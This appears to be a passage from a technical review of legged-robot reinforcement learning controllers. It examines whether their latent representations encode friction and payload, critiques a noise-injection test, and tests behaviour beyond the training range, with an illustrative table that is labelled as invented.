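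The effect of a push also depends on when in the stride it occurs. Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023), in *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, pushed the memory of a simulated ANYmal along its main directions of variation, without using a probe. A push along the strongest direction shifted the timing of the gait when the memory was moving along that direction, but had almost no effect at a later moment, when the memory was moving at right angles to it. A single push that has no effect therefore doesn't show that the policy ignores that direction.

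### Add noise: the claim that RMA hardly adapts

Adding noise to the latent takes one line of code, but a lack of effect is difficult to interpret. The best example is a student report from Shanghai Jiao Tong University by Yichao Zhong (2024), *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Control of Quadrupedal Robots*. (Its header, which calls it an ICLR 2024 conference paper, is part of that conference's template and isn't evidence of publication.) Zhong trained an RMA-style controller for the A1 with 12 latent numbers, each between −1 and 1, and added noise to each one:

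z ← clip(z + u, −1, 1), with u uniform between −σ and σ

The clip function sets values above 1 to 1 and values below −1 to −1. As σ rose from 0 to 2, the error in following speed commands hardly changed for either the teacher or the student. Zhong describes the noise at σ = 2 as "totally pure noise" and concludes that RMA is robust but has little adaptivity.

It isn't. At σ = 2, z + u is uniform between z − 2 and z + 2, which leaves three possible outcomes:

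- The result is clipped to 1, with probability (1 + z)/4.
- The result is clipped to −1, with probability (1 − z)/4.
- The result stays between −1 and 1, with probability ½ and an average of 0.

The mean is therefore

E[z after noise] = (1 + z)/4 − (1 − z)/4 = z/2

So half the signal survives on average. Larger σ doesn't remove it completely either, because the mean is then z/σ.

A single noisy value contains little information. If z is uniform between −1 and 1, the R² for estimating it from one value is only 1/8. But if z stays constant and the simulation draws new noise at every step, the average of n values gives

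R² = n / (n + 7)

This is 0.5 after 7 steps and 0.88 after 50. The robot's body can do some of this averaging because its legs and trunk have inertia and can't fully follow joint targets that jump at random 50 or 100 times a second. If the targets depend roughly linearly on the latent, the robot will move much as if the policy had received z/2.

Zhong doesn't state how often the noise changes. If each draw lasted for a whole walk, the policy would receive a constant wrong latent, and the small effect would be much better evidence that the policy doesn't use the latent. A stronger test would use a latent from a randomly chosen robot in other conditions and keep it for the whole walk.

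#### Evidence against the claim in Zhong's own results

The teacher and student in Zhong's report share the same base policy and differ only in where the latent comes from. If the latent hardly mattered, they would perform almost equally well. These are their average speed errors in m/s over all terrains, along with those of a separate policy trained without the long history:

| Condition | Teacher's latent | Student's latent | No long history |
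|---|---|---|---|
| Friction 0.1 | 0.137 | 0.345 | 0.255 |
| Friction 1.0 | 0.138 | 0.347 | 0.230 |
| Added mass 0.5 kg | 0.134 | 0.335 | 0.243 |
| Added mass 10 kg | 0.157 | 0.457 | 0.356 |
| Command of 2 m/s | 0.149 | 0.943 | 0.413 |

The student's error is at least 2.5 times the teacher's in every row, so the latent matters. This is compatible with the noise result if fast noise averages out while the student's errors persist from step to step.

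The table doesn't show which information matters. Zhong doesn't list the teacher's privileged inputs, and they may include terrain or body velocity. On rough ground without stairs, the errors at 2 m/s are closer together, at 0.136 and 0.270, so part of the latent's value may come from information about steps. The student's error is almost the same at friction 0.1 and 1.0, which gives no sign that it comes from missing information about friction.

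Zhong also tested a teacher whose encoder had first learned to predict the next joint positions and velocities. Noise did affect this version, and Zhong takes that as proof of adaptivity. But the encoder's input is just the current observation and the previous action. The policy may have relied on the encoder's output for information about the joints. Noise would then hurt performance even if the latent contained nothing about friction or payload.

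### When one gait is enough

Zhong may still be right that the controller had little need to adapt to friction or payload. The noise test varied only the speed command and the noise level. The default evaluation ranges, 0.5 to 1.25 for friction and 0 to 2.5 kg for added mass, are much narrower than RMA's training ranges of 0.05 to 4.5 and 0 to 6 kg. If a gait never needs a ratio of tangential to normal force above 0.5, its feet will not slip anywhere in Zhong's friction range, and telling floors apart by friction would not help the policy.

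For payload, the benefit of adapting grows quickly with the range. Suppose that the ideal correction to a joint target is k times the payload, and that payloads are uniform over a range of width w. A policy without payload information does best with the average correction, which leaves a mean squared error of

k²w² / 12

A 6 kg range therefore makes adaptation 5.8 times as valuable as a 2.5 kg range. Zhong's table fits this pattern. As added mass increases from 0.5 to 10 kg, the error rises by 0.023 m/s with the teacher's latent but by 0.113 m/s for the policy without the long history. The teacher's other inputs could explain part of this difference.

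Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) show in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* that a policy can work under some changes in dynamics without adapting. They trained controllers for Unitree's Laikago quadruped with one fixed set of physical parameters and no history or latent. The real robot could trot with an extra 10 kg on its back. It also tolerated a position gain of 27 instead of the 40 used in training, and 16 ms of added delay. When they randomized mass, inertia, gain and delay during training, the top trotting speed fell from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s.

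Delay was the exception. Policies trained without randomization failed at delays above 17 ms, while one trained with random delays of up to 20 ms could handle 32 ms. Xie and colleagues conclude that developers should randomize only the parameters that matter.

Xie and colleagues' results are good evidence that a quadruped can tolerate a moderate payload without estimating it. They are weaker evidence about how well it walks, because a robot passed each test by staying balanced for more than ten seconds, even if it didn't follow the speed command. Xie and colleagues report no friction tests, since friction had not been a significant problem for them in practice. They accept that policies meant to adapt to difficult terrain need randomization in training.

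Dai and colleagues tested a two-legged robot with a 15 kg payload and on oiled ground, and their ordinary randomized policy failed all five trials in each condition. After they retrained the policy with about 30 minutes of real data per task, the robot succeeded in four of five trials with the payload and all five on oil. This result shows a need for adaptation, but not that a latent can provide it.

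If freezing or swapping the latent has no effect, that result holds only for the range of conditions tested. Repeating the test on low-friction ground and with heavy loads, within the training range, shows whether the policy starts to use the latent when one gait is no longer enough.

### Combine the probe with the intervention

In the table below, "used" means that changing only the quantity in question alters the gait more than a control change of similar size.

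| Decodable? | Used? | Most likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The policy acts on the quantity | Check that the gait changes in a sensible direction |
| Yes | No | Current sensor readings or one robust gait are enough in the tested conditions | Repeat with pushes and more extreme conditions |
| No | Yes | The probe missed the quantity, or the intervention changed something else too | Try a nonlinear probe and a cleaner swap |
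| No | No | The latent probably lacks the quantity, or the policy doesn't need it | Probe the raw history to see whether motion reveals it |

DynaMITE belongs in the last row because Chamachot found almost nothing with either probes or clamping. Pan and colleagues' terrain estimate is decodable, but without an intervention to test whether the controller uses it, it could belong in either of the first two rows. RMA's policy clearly uses its latent as a whole, but placing friction in the table would still require fitting a friction probe and running a swap that changes friction alone.

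## How the inferred properties hold up outside the training range

RMA's test ranges are barely wider than its training ranges, so its benchmark doesn't test what happens when a robot carries twice the load used in training or walks on sand. A robot can leave the training range in several ways, and each tends to cause a different error in the decoded value.

### Four kinds of shift

The simplest case is a parameter that goes beyond its training range. Suppose the simulator varied payload from 0 to 6 kg and the robot carries 10 kg. An ideal student averages over the training conditions that fit its history, and no average of payloads between 0 and 6 kg can exceed 6 kg. Its estimate should therefore level off near the top of the range, in addition to the shrinkage that already occurs within the range. Real networks follow this only roughly, because training doesn't constrain their output for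 inputs they never received. Their estimates may level off, keep rising more slowly or fall.

Each parameter can also stay within its training range but occur in a new combination with the others. If robots leaned strongly to one side in training only when they carried heavy loads, the network may treat a lean as a sign of weight. A light load strapped to one side would then raise the payload estimate. A sweep that varies one parameter at a time will not reveal this confounding.

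A third possibility is a cause that the simulator didn't contain, such as soft ground or a damaged leg. The network can only express its effects through quantities it knows. In a linear approximation, let θ be a familiar parameter, u the new cause, and a and b the changes that they produce in the history h:

h = h₀ + aθ + bu

An estimator with weights w that reads θ correctly in training (w·h₀ = 0 and w·a = 1) then outputs

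θ̂ = w·h = θ + (w·b)u

Training without u does not push w·b to zero. For example, if feet in training moved after touchdown only when they slipped, the network may estimate low friction when a foot sinks into sand.

Finally, the same ground produces different data when the robot changes its gait, as Fulcher, Caporale and colleagues showed on sand in *Effect of Gait Design on Proprioceptive Sensing of Terrain Properties* (2025). Their 12 kg quadruped crossed damp sand at three levels of firmness, first with a slow crawl that pressed each foot down at 8 cm/s, then with an ordinary trot. For each step they calculated the penetration resistance, which is how fast the force on the foot rises as it sinks. Reference measurements with a leg on a fixed stand were 3.4, 6.8 and 21.3 N/cm. The crawl estimates were close to all three values, while the trot estimates distinguished loose from firm sand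 but were too high at every firmness. The feet hit the sand at over 50 cm/s in the trot, so the estimated force included the inertia of the sand and the leg.

Fulcher and colleagues used a formula rather than a latent, but a probe can fail in the same way. If a new gait shifts the latent by Δc, the estimate from a probe with weights w is off by w·Δc, even though the latent may still distinguish the surfaces. Refitting the probe corrects this error, but it can't help if the latent contains less information about the surface under the new gait, as when a robot stops slipping and its motion no longer depends on friction.

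### A sweep beyond the range

The following test separates these errors:

1. Fit the probe on robots whose parameters all lie within the training range, and check it on other such robots.
2. Freeze the probe and raise one parameter step by step beyond the range, with new robots at every value. Then change two parameters together, and repeat with another gait and with a cause the simulator lacked in training.
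3. Plot the estimated value against the true one, with one point per robot. At any single true value R² is undefined, so report the average error and the spread there.
4. Refit the probe on half of the out-of-range robots and score it on the other half. If the score recovers, the latent still contains the quantity and the old probe was at fault. If it doesn't, a probe of the raw history can show whether the encoder lost the information or the motion never contained it.
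5. At every value, record falls and speed errors, once with the student's latent and once with the teacher's.

A friction sweep is also informative only if the robot slips. *TRACE* (2026), which trains a motion estimator for legged robots, causes slips by suddenly lowering the friction under a planted foot to between 0.3 and 0.4, from a usual range of 0.4 to 1.2. In a payload sweep, heavily loaded robots may fall early, so the probe should use only data from before a fall.

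The numbers below are invented to illustrate a payload sweep. The controller trained on loads of 0 to 6 kg.

| True payload (kg) | Average estimate, original probe (kg) | Average estimate, refitted probe (kg) | Success, student's latent | Success, teacher's latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | – | 98% | 99% |
| 3 | 3.0 | – | 97% | 98% |
| 6 | 5.4 | – | 95% | 96% |
| 8 | 6.2 | 8.5 | 88% | 92% |
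| 10 | 6.8 | 10.0 | 60% | 85% |
| 12 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 25% | 40% |

Inside the training range, the payload estimates have a slope of 0.8 against the true payload, which is ordinary shrinkage. Outside it, the slope falls to 0.3. If the estimates for individual robots scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.3 kg, the original probe has an R² of −3.4 over the three heaviest loads. Rescaling its output to fit those loads raises the R² to 0.73, so the latent still distinguishes 8 kg from 12 kg. If the average estimates had been 6.2, 6.25 and 6.3 kg with the same scatter, rescaling would have raised the R² to only 0.02. A full refit might then find the payload elsewhere in the latent, but if that also failed, the problem would be in the encoder or the motion data.

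Refitting the probe doesn't change the policy, which may still respond to a 12 kg load as if it weighed 7 kg. The last two columns show how much this could matter. Using the teacher's latent would prevent 25 failures per 100 runs at 10 kg but only 15 at 12 kg, where most runs would fail even with it.

Good performance, in turn, doesn't imply good estimates. DynaMITE lost little reward under shifted conditions even though probes found almost nothing in its latent.

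Yang and colleagues ran a real payload sweep in simulation for their CARO study, without a probe. All their controllers trained on flat ground with at most 3 kg of added mass. The test multiplied the 5.6 kg trunk mass by up to three and used five terrains, four of them new:

| Controller | 8.4 kg added | 11.2 kg added |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1.0% | 0% |
| RMA | 84.6% | 36.4% |
| CARO | 87.4% | 64.5% |

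RMA still did very well with almost three times its maximum training load, but its performance fell sharply at heavier loads. The robot's strength can't fully explain that decline, because CARO succeeded much more often with the same robot and training conditions. CARO gives the policy one extra number per joint, which estimates the torque, beyond what was commanded, that would account for the joint's motion in a simple model of the robot. When the trunk mass suddenly doubled, this number rose at all four knees. It combines the effects of payload, contact and motor errors without distinguishing them. Yang and colleagues don't report RMA's latents, so it is unclear whether the latents levelled off or the policy responded badly to them. The results also come from one trained controller per method.

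### LOAD: known mass, wrong action

Ren, Zhu and Xiong (2026) come closest to the full test in *LOAD*. They compare estimates with true values within and beyond the training range, and also test policies that receive the true values. Their Unitree Go2 quadruped crosses narrow beams with sandbags in a basket on its back. In training, it carried zero to eight 1 kg bags, stacked at random.

Two separate GRUs process the robot's proprioception, gait phase and commands. One learns from reward and outputs six numbers with no assigned meaning. The other estimates how the torso, including basket and load, differs from the bare torso, with one output for mass, three for the centre of mass and six for rotational inertia. Ren and colleagues train this estimator on the simulator's true values with a squared-error loss, after scaling each value by its spread. The policy receives the estimates, but the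 reward used to train the policy can't change the estimator.

The mass output is half a logarithm:

θ₁ = ½ ln(m / m₀), so m = m₀ e^(2θ₁)

Here m is the mass of the loaded torso and m₀ is the mass of the bare torso. An error of 0.02 in θ₁ means an error of about 4% in mass, whatever the load.

In the main identification test, the robot carried 6 kg on its left side along a 20 cm beam in 1,024 simulated episodes. The average estimate of the sideways centre of mass quickly reached the true value, but the estimates of mass and inertia stayed too high throughout the crossing.

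Shrinkage toward the average training load of 4 kg would lower the estimate for a 6 kg load, so it can't explain the high mass estimate. The unusual combination of mass and position might explain it. The basket has room for three columns of bags. If each bag is equally likely to land in any column, an imbalance as large as six bags on the left is four times as likely with eight bags as with six. An estimator that used only this imbalance would output 7.4 kg on average. The real estimator has other evidence, such as how far the joints sag, so this effect would be smaller. Repeating the test with 6 kg in the middle of the basket would show whether the load's position causes the error.

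Ren and colleagues then tested 1,024 random loads from 0 to 12 kg. Errors in mass, inertia and the height of the centre of mass were larger for 9–12 kg loads than for loads within the training range, while errors in the horizontal position of the centre of mass stayed small. This makes sense because the centre of even a 12 kg load is over the basket, as the training loads' centres were, but its weight and height are new.

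To find out what the estimates contribute to control, they trained six versions of the policy. These are the success rates reported for an 8 kg load on an 8 cm beam:

| Mass and inertia values the policy receives | Without the six learned numbers | With the six learned numbers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% | 91.7% |
| Estimated | 62.0% | 95.3% |
| True | 78.6% | not stated |

Even within the training range, the policy with the true values but no learned numbers does worse than the one with learned numbers but no physical values (91.7% versus 95.3%). The true values describe the torso, but the robot also has to deal with friction, delay and its recent motion, which the learned numbers can carry information about. The difference could be chance, since each rate comes from 192 trials of one trained policy.

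With loads of 10 to 12 kg, the policy that receives the true values but no learned numbers also performs worse. Estimation error can't be the cause, because the policy still knows the exact load, but it never learned to walk with loads this heavy. Identifying the load correctly therefore doesn't ensure that the robot can walk with it, and even a perfect probe score at 12 kg wouldn't show that the robot can cross the beam. Part of the decline may be physical, because Unitree's stated maximum payload for the Go2 is about 10–12 kg, depending on the version. A policy trained on loads up to 12 kg would show how much of the decline training can remove.

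The full LOAD policy's success rate drops from 95.3% at 8 kg to 69.8% at 10 kg on the same beam. A version that uses a camera instead of a simulated height map succeeds in fewer than half its runs with 12 kg on every beam tested. But moderate extrapolation worked on the real robot, which crossed a 15 cm beam with either 9 kg on one side or 11 kg spread evenly. These are the heaviest loads it carried across successfully, and Ren and colleagues don't state how many attempts failed.

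### Retraining on data from the new condition

A developer who knows the new condition in advance can record data in it and retrain. Dai and colleagues did this with the TRON 1, a 19 kg two-legged robot whose policy had trained with payloads up to 3 kg and friction from 0.4 to 1.2. Retraining raised its real-world success from zero to 80% with a 15 kg payload and to 100% on oiled ground. The method has four steps:

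1. Train the policy in simulation, along with a network that predicts the robot's next state from the last 16 steps.
2. Run 20 different versions of the policy on the robot in the new condition, for about 30 minutes in total.
3. Fine-tune the prediction network on these recordings.
4. Fine-tune the policy by reinforcement learning inside the prediction network, with a penalty for entering states where its predictions are uncertain.

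The prediction network needs training data from varied policies. When Dai and colleagues trained it on data from a single policy, it predicted steady walking for a policy that collapsed immediately in the simulator.

There were only five trials per condition, so the 80% is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 28% to 99%, and the 100% with anything above 48%. On hardware, the only comparison was with the original policy. The simulated tests include more methods:

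| Method | Success with 15 kg | Success at friction 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Original narrow randomization | 3.3% | 53.7% |
| Wide randomization | 0% | 0% |
| RMA | 70.0% | 94.7% |
| System identification, then retraining | 96.0% | 0% |
| Learned prediction network, then retraining | 97.3% | 98.7% |

The RMA version was trained with payloads up to 20 kg and friction down to 0.05, so both conditions were inside its training range and its 70% result does not measure extrapolation. That result also varied widely across three training runs, with a standard deviation of 26 points. Under the policy with wide randomization, the robot stayed up by walking on its knees, which Dai and colleagues counted as failure.

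System identification adjusts added mass and friction until a simulation reproduces the recorded motion, then trains a policy with the fitted values. On the slippery floor, it estimated a friction of 0.89 when the true value was 0.25, and the resulting policy failed every time. Dai and colleagues attribute the failures to the biased estimate but don't establish what caused the bias. The test simulator may handle contact differently from the training simulator, and the fit, which could adjust only added mass and friction, may have compensated with a higher friction value. The learned prediction network avoids this problem because it can change its predictions without attributing the change to friction or mass.

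### Failures within the range and adaptation far beyond it

A robot can fall even when every disturbance is within its training limits. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained a second network to find sequences of disturbances that make ANYmal controllers fall. Four standard push tests never made a simple blind controller fall in 1,000 simulated trials, but the learned sequence, with the same maximum force, always did. A controller trained with random pushes of that strength withstood more but still fell, even though only the order and timing of the pushes were new to it.

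They also tested the controller by Miki and colleagues, which had performed well in a demanding underground robotics competition. Individually, small errors in the robot's estimated orientation, changing speed commands and weak forces on its feet could not make the robot fall, but any two of them together could, so testing one disturbance at a time would have missed these failures. Fine-tuning the controller with the learned disturbances in 5% of cases made it more robust and changed its speed error by less than 0.01 m/s.

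Shi and colleagues show that random tests can greatly overestimate a controller's worst-case performance. They don't probe the controller's latent, so their results can't show whether a failure came from a wrong estimate of the conditions or a wrong response to them. A probe's average error may similarly understate its worst-case error, and an analyst could test this by searching for walks within the training limits that make the probe's error as large as possible.

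There is also evidence that controllers can adapt to conditions far outside their training. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one transformer policy on a very large collection of randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The policy's memory can reach back about 18 seconds, compared with half a second in RMA, and persists after a fall. In simulation, it covered an average of 96% of the distance to a goal on ten existing robots that were not in the training set. A GRU policy with the same training covered 37%, so training on varied robots was not enough alone.

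When Liu and colleagues doubled the randomization ranges, the simulated robots stayed upright longer if they had more time to adapt beforehand. With one knee locked in software, a real Go2 first tipped forwards, then walked on its other three legs after 2–3 seconds. It also learned to walk on stilts, and a robot with its lower legs removed started walking after 7–8 seconds (a caption gives "tens of seconds"). These were demonstrations, without reported success rates.

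The policy had never trained on a three-legged robot, but its training included large variations in joint limits. A locked knee is similar to a joint with almost no range, so the network may have responded to it as if it were such a joint and still produced a suitable gait. Li and colleagues trained their Go2 controller directly on restricted joints. With the joints of one front leg limited to 30% of their range, the real robot succeeded in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 2 of 10 without adaptation. At 10% of the range, it succeeded in 3, compared with none without adaptation.

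LocoFormer is good evidence that longer memory and more varied training improve behaviour outside the training range, though it used about 500 times as much compute as a policy for one robot. It is weaker evidence that body parameters can be decoded from the network's internal activity. That activity starts out similar for four humanoid designs and forms separate clusters within five seconds, which Liu and colleagues interpret as internal models of each body. But different bodies walk differently, so the clusters may reflect gait. Nobody has fitted a probe for mass or friction to this network.

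### Measuring hidden parameters on a real robot

Running the sweep on hardware requires true values to compare with the estimates. Most of them need only simple equipment.

- **Friction.** Kim and colleagues used a spring scale to measure the horizontal force at which their standing quadruped began to slip, then took its weight into account. If a 12 kg robot slips at 22 N, the coefficient is 22 / (12 × 9.81) = 0.19. The dragged weight that Margolis and colleagues used measures friction during sliding, which is often somewhat lower than the friction that has to be overcome to start a slip.
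- **Payload and centre of mass.** A scale gives the payload, which should include any mount (the basket in LOAD weighs 0.76 kg). To locate the centre of mass, put the front feet on one scale and the hind feet on another. If the feet are a distance L apart and the readings are F₁ in front and F₂ behind, the centre of mass is L·F₁ / (F₁ + F₂) ahead of the hind feet. Readings for the left and right feet give the sideways position.
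- **Motor strength.** Hold the leg still, command a known torque and measure the force at the foot. A torque of 10 N·m on a 20 cm lever should produce 50 N, so a reading of 45 N means a strength of 0.9. Scaling down the commanded torque in software imitates a weak motor with a known strength.
- **Leg damage.** Li and colleagues restricted joints in software by making the motors resist strongly outside a chosen range. The analyst then knows the exact restriction and can remove it afterwards.
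- **Soft ground.** Push a rod or a spare leg in slowly and record force against depth, as Fulcher and colleagues did. Sand needs several measurements and fresh preparation between runs. Their loosest sand had an average resistance of 3.4 N/cm with a spread of 1.3, and a robot's own steps can compact it.

Even a careful measurement may differ from the simulator value that best reproduces the robot's motion, because the simulator simplifies contact and motors. Testing changes as well as absolute values is therefore useful. If adding 2 kg raises the payload estimate by 2 kg, the probe is tracking the load correctly over that interval, even if every estimate is 1 kg too high.
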